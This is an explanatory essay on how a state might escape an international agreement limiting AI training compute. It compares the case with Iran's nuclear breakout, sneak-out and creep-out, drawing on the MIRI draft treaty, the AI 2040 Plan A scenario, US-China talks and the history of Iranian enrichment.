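# Breakout, sneak-out and creep-out: three ways a state could escape limits on AI development

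## What an AI limit would restrict, and three ways to escape it

Breakout, sneak-out and creep-out are three ways a state can escape a limit it has accepted. In a breakout, the state openly abandons the limit, by withdrawing from the agreement or violating it, and then pursues what the limit forbade as fast as it can. In a sneak-out, it stays in the agreement and does the forbidden work in secret. In a creep-out, it also stays in the agreement, but gains the forbidden capability in steps too small or ambiguous to provoke a strong response. The terms come from analysis of Iran's nuclear programme and apply just as well to an agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

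States have never tried a large-scale agreement to limit AI development, so the evidence on how one might fail comes mostly from draft treaties, modeling and comparisons with arms control. How it might fail also depends heavily on what the agreement would count. Most proposals count computer chips and the arithmetic they perform when training AI models.

### How developers build a model

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training, not an engineer, sets their values. In pretraining, the longest stage for most models so far, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction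 that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned a lot of language, facts and programming, but it is still a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the model useful. Developers fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the finished model for users. It doesn't change the weights, but it also requires chips, and a model that computes for longer before answering often answers better.

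All three activities are arithmetic, and the usual unit for it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. A rule of thumb puts it, for pretraining, at

training compute ≈ 6 × (active weights) × (training tokens),

because each weight that takes part in processing a token costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the computer works out the correction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has by its developer's figures 37 billion active weights per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

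The common yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, and one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so it is fair to assume that it runs at 40% of that speed. At this rate a single H100 would need some 260 years to train DeepSeek-V3, and 2,000 of them would need about seven weeks. Developers therefore train such models in data centres, which are buildings with thousands of chips, fast links between them, and enough power and cooling to run them all on one job.

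### Why most proposals count chips

Chips are only one source of AI progress. The think tank CFG lists four trends that have reinforced each other: better hardware, more efficient algorithms and use of data, rising investment, and new training methods. Hardware is by far the easiest of these to inspect. An algorithm fits in a short paper, and anyone who copies a model's weights onto a few disks has the model, but chips are expensive physical objects with a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty proposal notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines used to fabricate them.

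Limiting what models can do would be more direct than limiting the compute used to train them, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer it. But nobody can predict a new model's capabilities with confidence before training, and a ban that takes effect only after a dangerous model exists comes too late. Training compute can serve as a proxy because it can be known beforehand.

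Access to chips is an imperfect proxy for AI capability. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls it the most important ingredient in AI development and credits American export controls with holding China back. The company has an interest in that policy, but it also says that Chinese laboratories have come close to the American ones despite the controls, through talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

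Better algorithms steadily weaken a cap fixed in FLOP, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves after one year what took 3 × 10^24 before, which is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Analysts correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal amounts yield roughly equal capability.

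### The MIRI draft: cap the training

Two proposals show the range of what states might agree to. The stricter is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It is meant to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until the safety problems are solved, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections.

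The training cap, the most compute that an agreement permits for training one model, is 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal under supervision. The developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance, and may use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The draft sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their weights are public. A treaty cannot recall public weights, but it can forbid large modifications to those models.

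The chip rules back up the training rules. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility and on a register, which the state updates at least every 90 days. Any transfer of chips needs two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Chips on the register are called declared compute, and chips that inspectors do not know about are called hidden compute.

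The number 16 looks oddly small. It follows from the cap. Sixteen H100s at 10^15 operations per second and 40% use deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and 10^24 divided by that is about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. Anyone who stays below the registration line would need half a decade to reach the cap, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Scher and colleagues themselves assume a more efficient cheat, who computes with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's speed, and keeps it 50% busy. Their figure is two years. (The lower precision does not shrink the total on paper, since the draft counts every operation in whatever format gives the higher number.)

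| Training compute | Rule above this line | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% use | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The draft pays too little attention to the middle row. The registration line protects the main cap quite well but protects the ceiling on modifying existing models poorly, because a laboratory with 16 unregistered chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could exceed that ceiling within months. A lower line would help, but according to the draft, a line of 16 is already likely to be hard to police, and it was chosen partly because small clusters become ever harder to find.

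Because better algorithms would make any cap less effective, the draft treaty also restricts research. States would have to stop work on more efficient general-purpose training, on faster AI chips, and on ways to spread a training run over many distant sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. The treaty allows sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on their facilities. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that these measures would be technically sufficient if states adopted them at once, but warned that this would become less true with delay.

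### Plan A: let compute grow, hold back the research

The other reference case is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast with a bad ending, but *Plan A* is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a verified deal that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal tracks chips about as thoroughly as the MIRI draft does. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short outside summary, gives the target as 98.5% of chips, in audited sites. But the deal treats the tracked chips very differently. Data centres keep multiplying, and AI advances quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when models reach the level of a human genius, while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend.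 Then millions of these models go into use. Most of the progress comes from additional compute, and the deal deliberately limits progress in algorithms, especially runaway progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement challenged this choice. One objected that the discovery of a much better algorithm would be most dangerous in a world full of data centres, because the hardware to exploit it would already be running. Another wanted to restrict the supply of chips heavily instead and tolerate whatever algorithmic progress remained, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. A third wanted penalties for researchers who share certain ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was open to that if the political will appeared, but worried that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

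The dispute affects how a state could escape the limits. Under the MIRI draft, a cheat would have to obtain chips, or an algorithm that gets much more out of a few chips. Under Plan A, enormous numbers of chips are already legally in place, and supervision of their use keeps them from forbidden work. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo suggests a milder version of the same idea, compute budgets, such as a rule that companies spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and at most 20% on research.

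For now, it is doubtful that anyone could supervise so much hardware. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the verification system as not started or not on track. He also argues that even the best monitoring cannot give a state a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or its relative power have changed. Engineers may eventually build the missing technology, but that would not solve the problem of motives, which applies equally to the MIRI draft.

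### Three paths on two axes

The three paths differ in whether the state acts openly and whether it moves suddenly. The examples below assume the MIRI rules and chips at 40% use.

| Path | Open or hidden | Sudden or gradual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Open | Sudden | A state expels the inspectors and puts 100,000 declared H100s on a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes a month |
| Sneak-out | Hidden | Either | A member trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s in an unregistered hall, which takes two months |
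| Creep-out | Mostly open | Gradual | A member keeps every run just under 10^24 FLOP while better algorithms make each one more capable |

In practice, the three routes would overlap. A state could hide chips for years and then withdraw, combining a sneak-out with a breakout, and a creep-out may well involve some concealment. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for any attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it, whether open or secret. Here the word refers only to open attempts.

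Different rules work against different escape paths. Registers and inspections work against sneak-out by making compute harder to hide. They do nothing against breakout, in which a government violates the limits openly. For that case, the MIRI draft relies on sanctions, the threat of force, and the concentration of chips in a limited number of known places, where others could disable them. Neither set of measures helps much against creep-out, in which no single act is an obvious violation. There, the draft relies on research restrictions and a technical body that can lower the thresholds unless Washington or Beijing vetoes the change.

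### What binds states in December 2026

As of December 2026, there is no binding international cap on training compute or AI chips. Neither cap could work without the United States and China, which have got as far as talks that have already lapsed once. The two countries held their first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the agreements of autumn 2026, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries and said the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington.

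Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start again in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the superintelligence that MIRI wants to ban.

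The US-China agenda is modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. There is no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

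The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, so that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides keep to it, the understanding covers only the military use of AI and does not restrict training.

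The US and Chinese governments remain opponents on chips, which any cap would have to cover. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their dispute over export controls was still open after the Shenzhen meeting. The United States restricts how much computing power China can buy, and the most advanced AI chip it licenses for sale there is Nvidia's H200, a close successor of the H100. But it has accepted no such limit for itself, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tries to build its own chips.

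## How the distinction arose in the Iranian nuclear case

Analysts worked out the three paths while arguing about Iran, where they had an agreement to study. From January 2016, Iran kept its uranium enrichment within agreed numerical limits, and international inspectors checked that it did. By early 2021 it had stopped observing the limits altogether, but it had not left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or built a bomb.

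### Enrichment, safeguards and the 2015 deal

About 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Iran uses gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. A single centrifuge separates very little, so Iranian engineers link about 170 of them into a cascade and collect the enriched gas at the end. Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to 4 or 5%, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons usually take about 90%.

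Gary Samore, who directs a Middle East research centre at Brandeis University, sets out breakout, sneak-out and creep-out side by side in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb* (2022). The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to any level up to weapons grade. Samore notes that the main difference is how the cascades are arranged, so Iran had been able to make weapons-grade uranium for many years and had chosen not to.

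The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, and its text sets no limit on the enrichment level. Iran's diplomats in Vienna were still pressing the latter point in December 2026, according to the Iranian state television report *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (Press TV, 2026). But members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. They declare their nuclear material and related facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declared sites and look for signs of undeclared ones.

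The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, added numerical limits to these rules. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, measured as UF6. For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. It had to give up about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20% and nearly all of a 7,000 kg stock enriched to lower levels, and to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. In return, it got relief from sanctions. The agency began verifying the limits on 16 January 2016, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

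### How analysts calculate breakout time

In the nuclear debate, breakout time usually means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The standard amount is 25 kg of uranium metal at 90%. Building the bomb itself comes on top. Roughly,

breakout time ≈ separation work still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year).

The remaining enrichment work depends on the starting material. The feed quantities below and the shares of work for low-enriched and 20% uranium come from Samore. The 99% figure comes from the standard formula for separation work.

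| Starting material | Feed needed for one bomb | U-238 atoms per U-235 atom | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,000 kg | 140 | none |
| Low-enriched (about 4.5%) | 1,000 kg | 21 | 75% |
| 20% | 200 kg | 4 | 90% |
| 60% | 60 kg | 0.7 | 99% |

The third column shows why most of the work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 U-238 atoms for every U-235 atom. Enriching it to 4.5%, a normal level for power reactor fuel, removes about 119 of them, while going from 20% to 90% removes fewer than four. A state with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore done three quarters of the work for a bomb without breaking any rule of the NPT. Training a legal AI model might likewise complete part of the work for a forbidden one. The 5,000 kg figure for natural uranium is probably too low if it refers to UF6, as Samore writes, because that much UF6 contains only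 about 24 kg of U-235 and a bomb needs 22.5 kg.

Specialists measure separation in separative work units (SWU). Producing one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 SWU, and an IR-1 delivers somewhat less than one per year. By the same formula, the 5,060 permitted machines would need 13 months at 0.9 SWU a year each. Using the permitted 300 kg of low-enriched gas would save about three months, but Iran would lose some time rearranging its cascades. The total comes to about a year, which is what the negotiators wanted.

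Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the year of breakout time was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes this and adds that the figure also became a political yardstick for judging the deal. The negotiators were seeking a warning margin, which is breakout time minus the time others need to detect the move and respond effectively. If detection and response take eleven months, a year of breakout time leaves a margin of only one month.

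Estimates for the same date can differ by a factor of two, but the trend is clear. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) attributes the differences to assumptions about how efficient Iran's newer centrifuges are, how long it would take to rearrange cascades, how many machines would break, and how much material would be lost as waste. The stock for May 2025 in the table comes from an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

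| Date | Iran's position | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 200 kg at 20%, more than 10,000 IR-1s running | 1–2 months (Samore), 2–3 months (Arms Control Association) |
| Under the deal | At most 300 kg at 3.67%, 5,060 IR-1s | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 1,088 kg at 2–4.5%, 6,100 IR-1s and some newer machines | 3–6 months (Arms Control Association) |
| 2022 | 238 kg at 20% and 43 kg at 60% | A few weeks (Samore), as little as one week (US State Department) |
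| May 2025 | 408.6 kg at 60% | Probably less than one week (US Defense Intelligence Agency) |

### Why a state might prefer to hide

In 2014, negotiators were deadlocked over how many of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges Iran could keep. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, James Acton (2014), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that limiting known centrifuges guards against a dash for the bomb at known plants, which states seeking the bomb don't attempt. The IAEA had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden work they should have reported, and none had openly diverted declared material. Acton attributed this to the quality of the inspections. The agency would probably notice the loss of even a small quantity of material from a declared plant, but a secret plant is harder to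 find. He advised Washington to concede some centrifuges in exchange for measures such as environmental sampling across the country and interviews with Iranian scientists without minders.

When the deal came, Acton was fairly satisfied with it. In *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015), he distinguished three ways Iran could cheat: it could renounce its commitments and expel the inspectors, misuse its declared plants, or build a secret parallel programme. Verification can't prevent the first, and he relied on the threat of American force to deter it. Inspectors would quickly catch the second. He considered the third most likely, since Iran had enriched uranium at four facilities and had failed to declare three of them as the rules required.

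Critics of the deal complained that Iran could delay access to a suspect site by up to 24 days. Acton replied that this hardly mattered, because traces of uranium stay on surfaces for years. Inspectors had found nuclear material at a workshop in Tehran and at the site of a bombed reactor in Syria, even after Iran and Syria had cleaned them up. Knowing where to look is harder, and the deal helped with this by having the IAEA monitor uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge parts. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert monitored goods or set up a second, secret supply chain, which would have given foreign intelligence more to find.

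Acton's six cases support his view less well than they seem to. They include only violations that were detected, so they can't be used to estimate how often hiding succeeds. A list of safeguards violators also almost necessarily leaves out anything like a creep-out, because a state can enrich more and more under inspection, or exploit a loosely worded clause, without breaching its safeguards agreement.

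His ranking of sneak-out above breakout was nevertheless close to the official American view. The US government long judged Iran more likely to use covert plants than declared ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that judgment was right, the one-year figure measured the less likely path, because it assumed Iran would use only its declared plants.

### When secrecy keeps failing

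Samore agrees with Acton that secrecy is attractive. A successful sneak-out would let Iran reveal a small arsenal once it already existed, when an attack would be far more dangerous. A breakout would expose Iran much earlier. In 2022, Iran could have made the material for a first bomb within weeks, but a second would have taken a few months more, and turning that material into a warhead could have taken a year or two. The United States and Israel would have known what Iran was doing throughout, and Iran would have had no arsenal to deter them.

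(Samore's breakout is not fully open, because he assumes that Iran would use its declared plants while trying to delay detection. Under the definitions used here, secret misuse of a declared plant is a sneak-out, which turns into a breakout once the state drops the pretence or shuts the inspectors out.)

Samore thought secrecy was impractical for Iran because its past attempts had failed. Around 1999 its leaders approved the AMAD Plan, which was to produce five nuclear weapons by 2004 with uranium from a secret plant. In 2002, an exiled opposition group published details of the enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and Iran suspended most of the plan the next year. German intelligence obtained extensive documents about the plan in 2006, the Western powers exposed Fordow in 2009, and Israeli agents stole an archive in 2018. Killings of scientists and sabotage at nuclear sites suggested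 that there were informers inside the programme. A new secret enrichment plant would take years to build, and Samore thought foreign agencies would very probably find it before it could start operating.

Acton and Samore draw different lessons from much the same history. For Acton, the repeated attempts show what Iran wants to do, and better inspections should make sure it fails again. Samore thinks the repeated failures give Iran's leaders a reason to try something else. His reading fits Iran's visible behaviour after 2018 better, and neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production of weapons material. But his argument depends heavily on the quality of foreign intelligence. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the precision of the 2025 strikes on Iran showed how deeply foreign intelligence,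 particularly Israel's Mossad, had penetrated the programme. A state whose programme was less deeply penetrated would have less reason to give up on secrecy.

### Two meanings of creep-out

Samore uses "creep-out" to mean a gradual expansion of enrichment at declared plants, under IAEA monitoring. He applies the term to Iran, which openly exceeded one limit of the 2015 deal after another. Each step was limited and reversible, so that no single step would provoke new sanctions or an attack. Each also gave Iran something to trade away in negotiations.

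Seven years earlier, Gary Gambill had used almost the same word for something else. His Middle East Forum article *Nuclear Creepout*, published within days of the July 2015 deal, predicted that Iran would officially comply while weakening the limits. His "creepout" covers any act, open or covert, legal or illegal, that erodes the restrictions without provoking serious reprisals. He thought the deal invited this because the other parties could reimpose sanctions only in full, through a Security Council resolution, which nobody would want to do over a small infraction.

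Gambill's best example concerns the 300 kg cap. Iran's centrifuges would keep producing low-enriched uranium, so staying under the cap meant continually diluting the surplus or selling it abroad. Gambill imagined that apparent inefficiency always left 100 kg somewhere in that process, and that a breakdown or a truckers' strike sometimes raised the amount to 200 kg. He doubted that anyone would cancel the deal over this, but estimated that a breakout starting at such a peak would take about a month less. The estimate is reasonable, because with the permitted centrifuges and the work figures given above, every extra 100 kg of low-enriched gas saves roughly a month.

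He also worried that Iran could quickly reconnect the thousands of centrifuges it disconnected under the deal. Iran did not have to destroy them, and nothing explicitly stopped it from training crews to reconnect them. Zohar Palti, a former head of intelligence at the Mossad, later argued in *A "Good Deal" with Iran* (2026) that Iran's most direct path to a rapid breakout came from its work on advanced centrifuges, which the deal largely permitted.

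Gambill has in mind ambiguous compliance, while Samore means openly exceeding limits in small steps. Precise wording and small penalties for small violations would help against ambiguous compliance, but they would do little about a state that announces exactly which limit it will exceed next. The outcome in that case depends on whether the other parties are willing to respond, and at what point.

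Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, classifies the paths differently. In the glossary of *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt 2023), "breakout" is the general term, and sneak-out, creep-out and overt breakout are varieties of it. He describes creep-out as a slow-motion breakout, in which a state increases production at monitored sites to give itself the option of later breaking out openly or diverting the material to a secret site. Creep-out in this sense shortens the other two paths, but it need not end in a bomb, because a state may be content to stay one step away.

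Eisenstadt deliberately broadens the term "breakout". Analysts usually reserve it for activities close to making a bomb, when a response may come too late. He would also count ambiguous acts, such as moving highly enriched uranium to an unmonitored site, so that a state with a record of violations can't profit from the ambiguity. The broader definition makes sense as a policy for drawing red lines, but it is less useful for predicting what a state will do because it groups quite different strategies under one name.

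### North Korea, Fordow and Iran after 2019

North Korea is the only NPT member that has completed an open breakout, according to Eisenstadt, and it had been caught trying to sneak out first. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the following month and tested a bomb in 2006. Some of its plutonium came from fuel rods that the IAEA had kept under seal until the expulsion. This qualifies Acton's claim that proliferators don't break out. No state had tried to take declared material while the inspectors were watching, but North Korea removed the inspectors and then took it. Creep-out explains little here under any of the definitions. The lesson is that once others have exposed a secret programme, secrecy loses much of its value and the state may prefer to finish in the open.

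Fordow began as a sneak-out and later became part of a creep-out. Under the AMAD Plan, Iran intended it to be the secret source of weapons-grade uranium. Acton recounts that Iran resumed tunnelling there in 2006 and declared the site only in September 2009, when Western agencies were about to reveal it. This was a sneak-out by everyone's definition, and it failed. But Iran kept the well-protected plant, now under inspection, and the deal let it keep about 1,000 centrifuges installed there as long as they didn't enrich uranium. In January 2021 Iran announced that it was resuming enrichment to 20% at Fordow, and the plant later became its main source of uranium enriched to 60%.

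Iran's steps from 2019 onward are the main example of creep-out. They followed President Trump's decision in May 2018 to take the United States out of the deal and reimpose sanctions. Iran kept complying for about a year, then announced in May 2019 that it would exceed one limit every two months until it got the economic relief it had been promised. The first steps were small, such as enriching uranium to about 4.5% and exceeding the stockpile limit by a few hundred kilograms. Larger ones followed in 2021. After the January announcement about Fordow, Iran stopped implementing its commitments under the deal altogether on 23 February. In April it began enriching to 60% in response to a sabotage attack on Natanz.

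None of this was ambiguous in Gambill's sense, because Iran notified the IAEA in advance and the agency's inspectors measured the results, which it then published, as the Arms Control Association stressed in 2020. Gambill was also wrong about the first years. The IAEA verified that Iran implemented its commitments until May 2019, and the US director of national intelligence judged in early 2018 that it was complying. But he proved right about punishment. Britain, France and Germany threatened to use "snapback", the clause that would restore UN sanctions, but held back for fear of upsetting talks on reviving the deal and invoked it only in August 2025.

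Gambill's version fits an earlier agreement better. In 2003, Iran promised the three European governments to suspend all enrichment. It kept making centrifuge parts and UF6, arguing that neither activity was enrichment, and the agreement collapsed within a year. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, Acton (2026) concludes that a precise but permissive agreement is better than a vague, strict one. He contrasts the failures of 2003 and 2004 with the 159-page deal of 2015, which worked as long as both sides kept to it.

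Iran's purpose remained unclear after 2019. The Arms Control Association took the careful pacing as support for Iran's claim that it wanted sanctions relief, not a bomb. Samore sees no need to choose between these purposes, because the same steps improved both Iran's bargaining position and its ability to build a weapon. Robert Kelley, a former weapons inspector quoted in Scientific American, read Iran's stopping at 60% enrichment as a message that it had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium.

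Eisenstadt's idea of creep-out as preparation fits the details best. Iran's steps cut its breakout time from a year to about a week. They also made a sneak-out easier, because Iran ended the monitoring of centrifuge production in February 2021 and had the deal's remaining surveillance equipment removed in June 2022. By 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never reconstruct what Iran had made in the meantime. Iran called its steps reversible, but it could not unlearn what it had learned about advanced centrifuges. State Department officials estimated that even a full return to the deal would have left breakout time below one year.

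### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Samore warned at the end of his 2022 paper that creep-out had worked for Iran so far but would become harder to sustain if the talks stayed stalled. He expected more sanctions and a growing danger of escalation as Iran approached a red line, such as producing small amounts of uranium enriched to 90% under inspection.

For almost three years Iran continued anyway. In December 2024 it began feeding uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5% into the Fordow cascades that produced 60% uranium. The product was still enriched to 60%, but output at Fordow rose to more than 34 kg a month, compared with about 5 kg a month for the whole country in 2022. These IAEA figures count only the uranium in the gas. Samore's 60 kg of gas for one bomb contains about 40 kg of uranium, so Fordow alone was making nearly enough material for one bomb every month, if enriched further. By 17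 May 2025 the stock at 60% had reached 408.6 kg, enough for ten bombs and almost 50% more than three months before.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States later struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting lasted until 24 June. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the sudden growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium prompted the American strikes. If that is right, Samore's warning came true at a lower level of enrichment than he expected, because Iran had not produced any 90% uranium. His account of timing was less accurate. Negotiations had protected Iran in 2021 and 2022 because the Europeans did not want to endanger the talks, but weeks of negotiations with Washington did not prevent the attack in June 2025.

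The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, is weaker evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat* (2026), there was no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or was working on a weapon, and American officials gave conflicting reasons for attacking, including Iran's missiles and an expected Israeli strike. The first attacks did not target nuclear facilities. Iran may have been attacked for capabilities it had built up earlier, but it wasn't visibly creeping further at the time.

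How much the bombing achieved is still in dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out in March that one US strategy document says the 2025 strikes "significantly degraded" the programme and another says they "obliterated" it. The experts consulted for *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran’s ‘essential denuclearization’* (Jacobson, 2026) thought the first campaign had probably set Iran back and the second had added little. Both American and Iranian officials say enrichment has not resumed.

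The strikes stopped the creep-out but ended most of the monitoring that had made it visible. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It later let inspectors into undamaged facilities but not into the bombed ones. The agency's last estimate of the 60% stock is 440.9 kg, and it can't verify where all of it is. In March 2026 it believed that a little over 200 kg lay in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran had said before the 2025 attacks that it would move nuclear material if attacked, and on 16 June 2025 it told the agency that it had taken such measures. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) concludes that Iran could have diverted some of the material to an undeclared site, and that it is very unlikely anyone has kept track of all the centrifuges.

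One Iranian enrichment plant no longer fits the usual division into declared and secret sites. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

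Diplomacy has not restored the inspections. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June 2026 that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear question, but the deadline passed in August without a deal, as Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) recounts. The memorandum committed Iran to keep the "status quo" of its programme but did not define the term. On the day of the signing, Acton warned that Iran might dig out its buried uranium and call this environmental protection. That would be creep-out in Gambill's sense, under an agreement much vaguer than the one he criticised.

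Iran remains in the NPT. Its foreign ministry said in November that Iran would honour its obligations for as long as it was a party, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). If Iran withdrew, it could start from a stock of uranium enriched to 60% that inspectors have not been able to check since June 2025.

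## Breakout: open withdrawal followed by a sprint

A state that broke out of an AI agreement would start with the chips, data centres, staff and permitted models it had built up as a member. The danger depends on how quickly the state could use them to develop the forbidden capability, and on whether anyone could stop it in time.

### The steps of a breakout

Much of the preparation is legal, or looks legal. A government can stockpile spare parts and network equipment, copy model weights to safe places, bring its best engineers together and move air defences closer to its data centres. Other states may notice some of this, but they can do little until the government visibly breaks a rule. The MIRI draft's research ban slightly reduces how much a government can legally prepare, because a member that developed a better training algorithm for later use would already be in violation.

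A government planning a breakout probably wouldn't give the 12 months' notice that the MIRI draft requires. It would more likely expel the inspectors first, as North Korea did. The expulsion would be the clearest warning other states get, and they could respond at once with sanctions, an embargo on chips and parts, or an ultimatum. But the draft allows attacks only as a last resort, and it takes time to find out that nothing else works.

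Companies own many of the declared chips, so the withdrawing government has to requisition them or order the owners to cooperate. This might take days on its own soil, but it is much harder if the chips are in another country or stop working without regular codes from a rival. Other states also know exactly where the declared chips are from the inspectors' register, which they can use as a list of targets.

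The state must then convert its data centres from inference to training. Most chips that serve customers can also train models, but a large training run needs fast links between thousands of them, and a data centre built only for inference may lack these. Rewiring it could take weeks or months. An agreement could keep such links out of inference centres, and an embargo on network equipment would then slow the conversion. But much AI development needs no rewiring. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks, which is inference. The state can also use the chips to run AI systems that do research.

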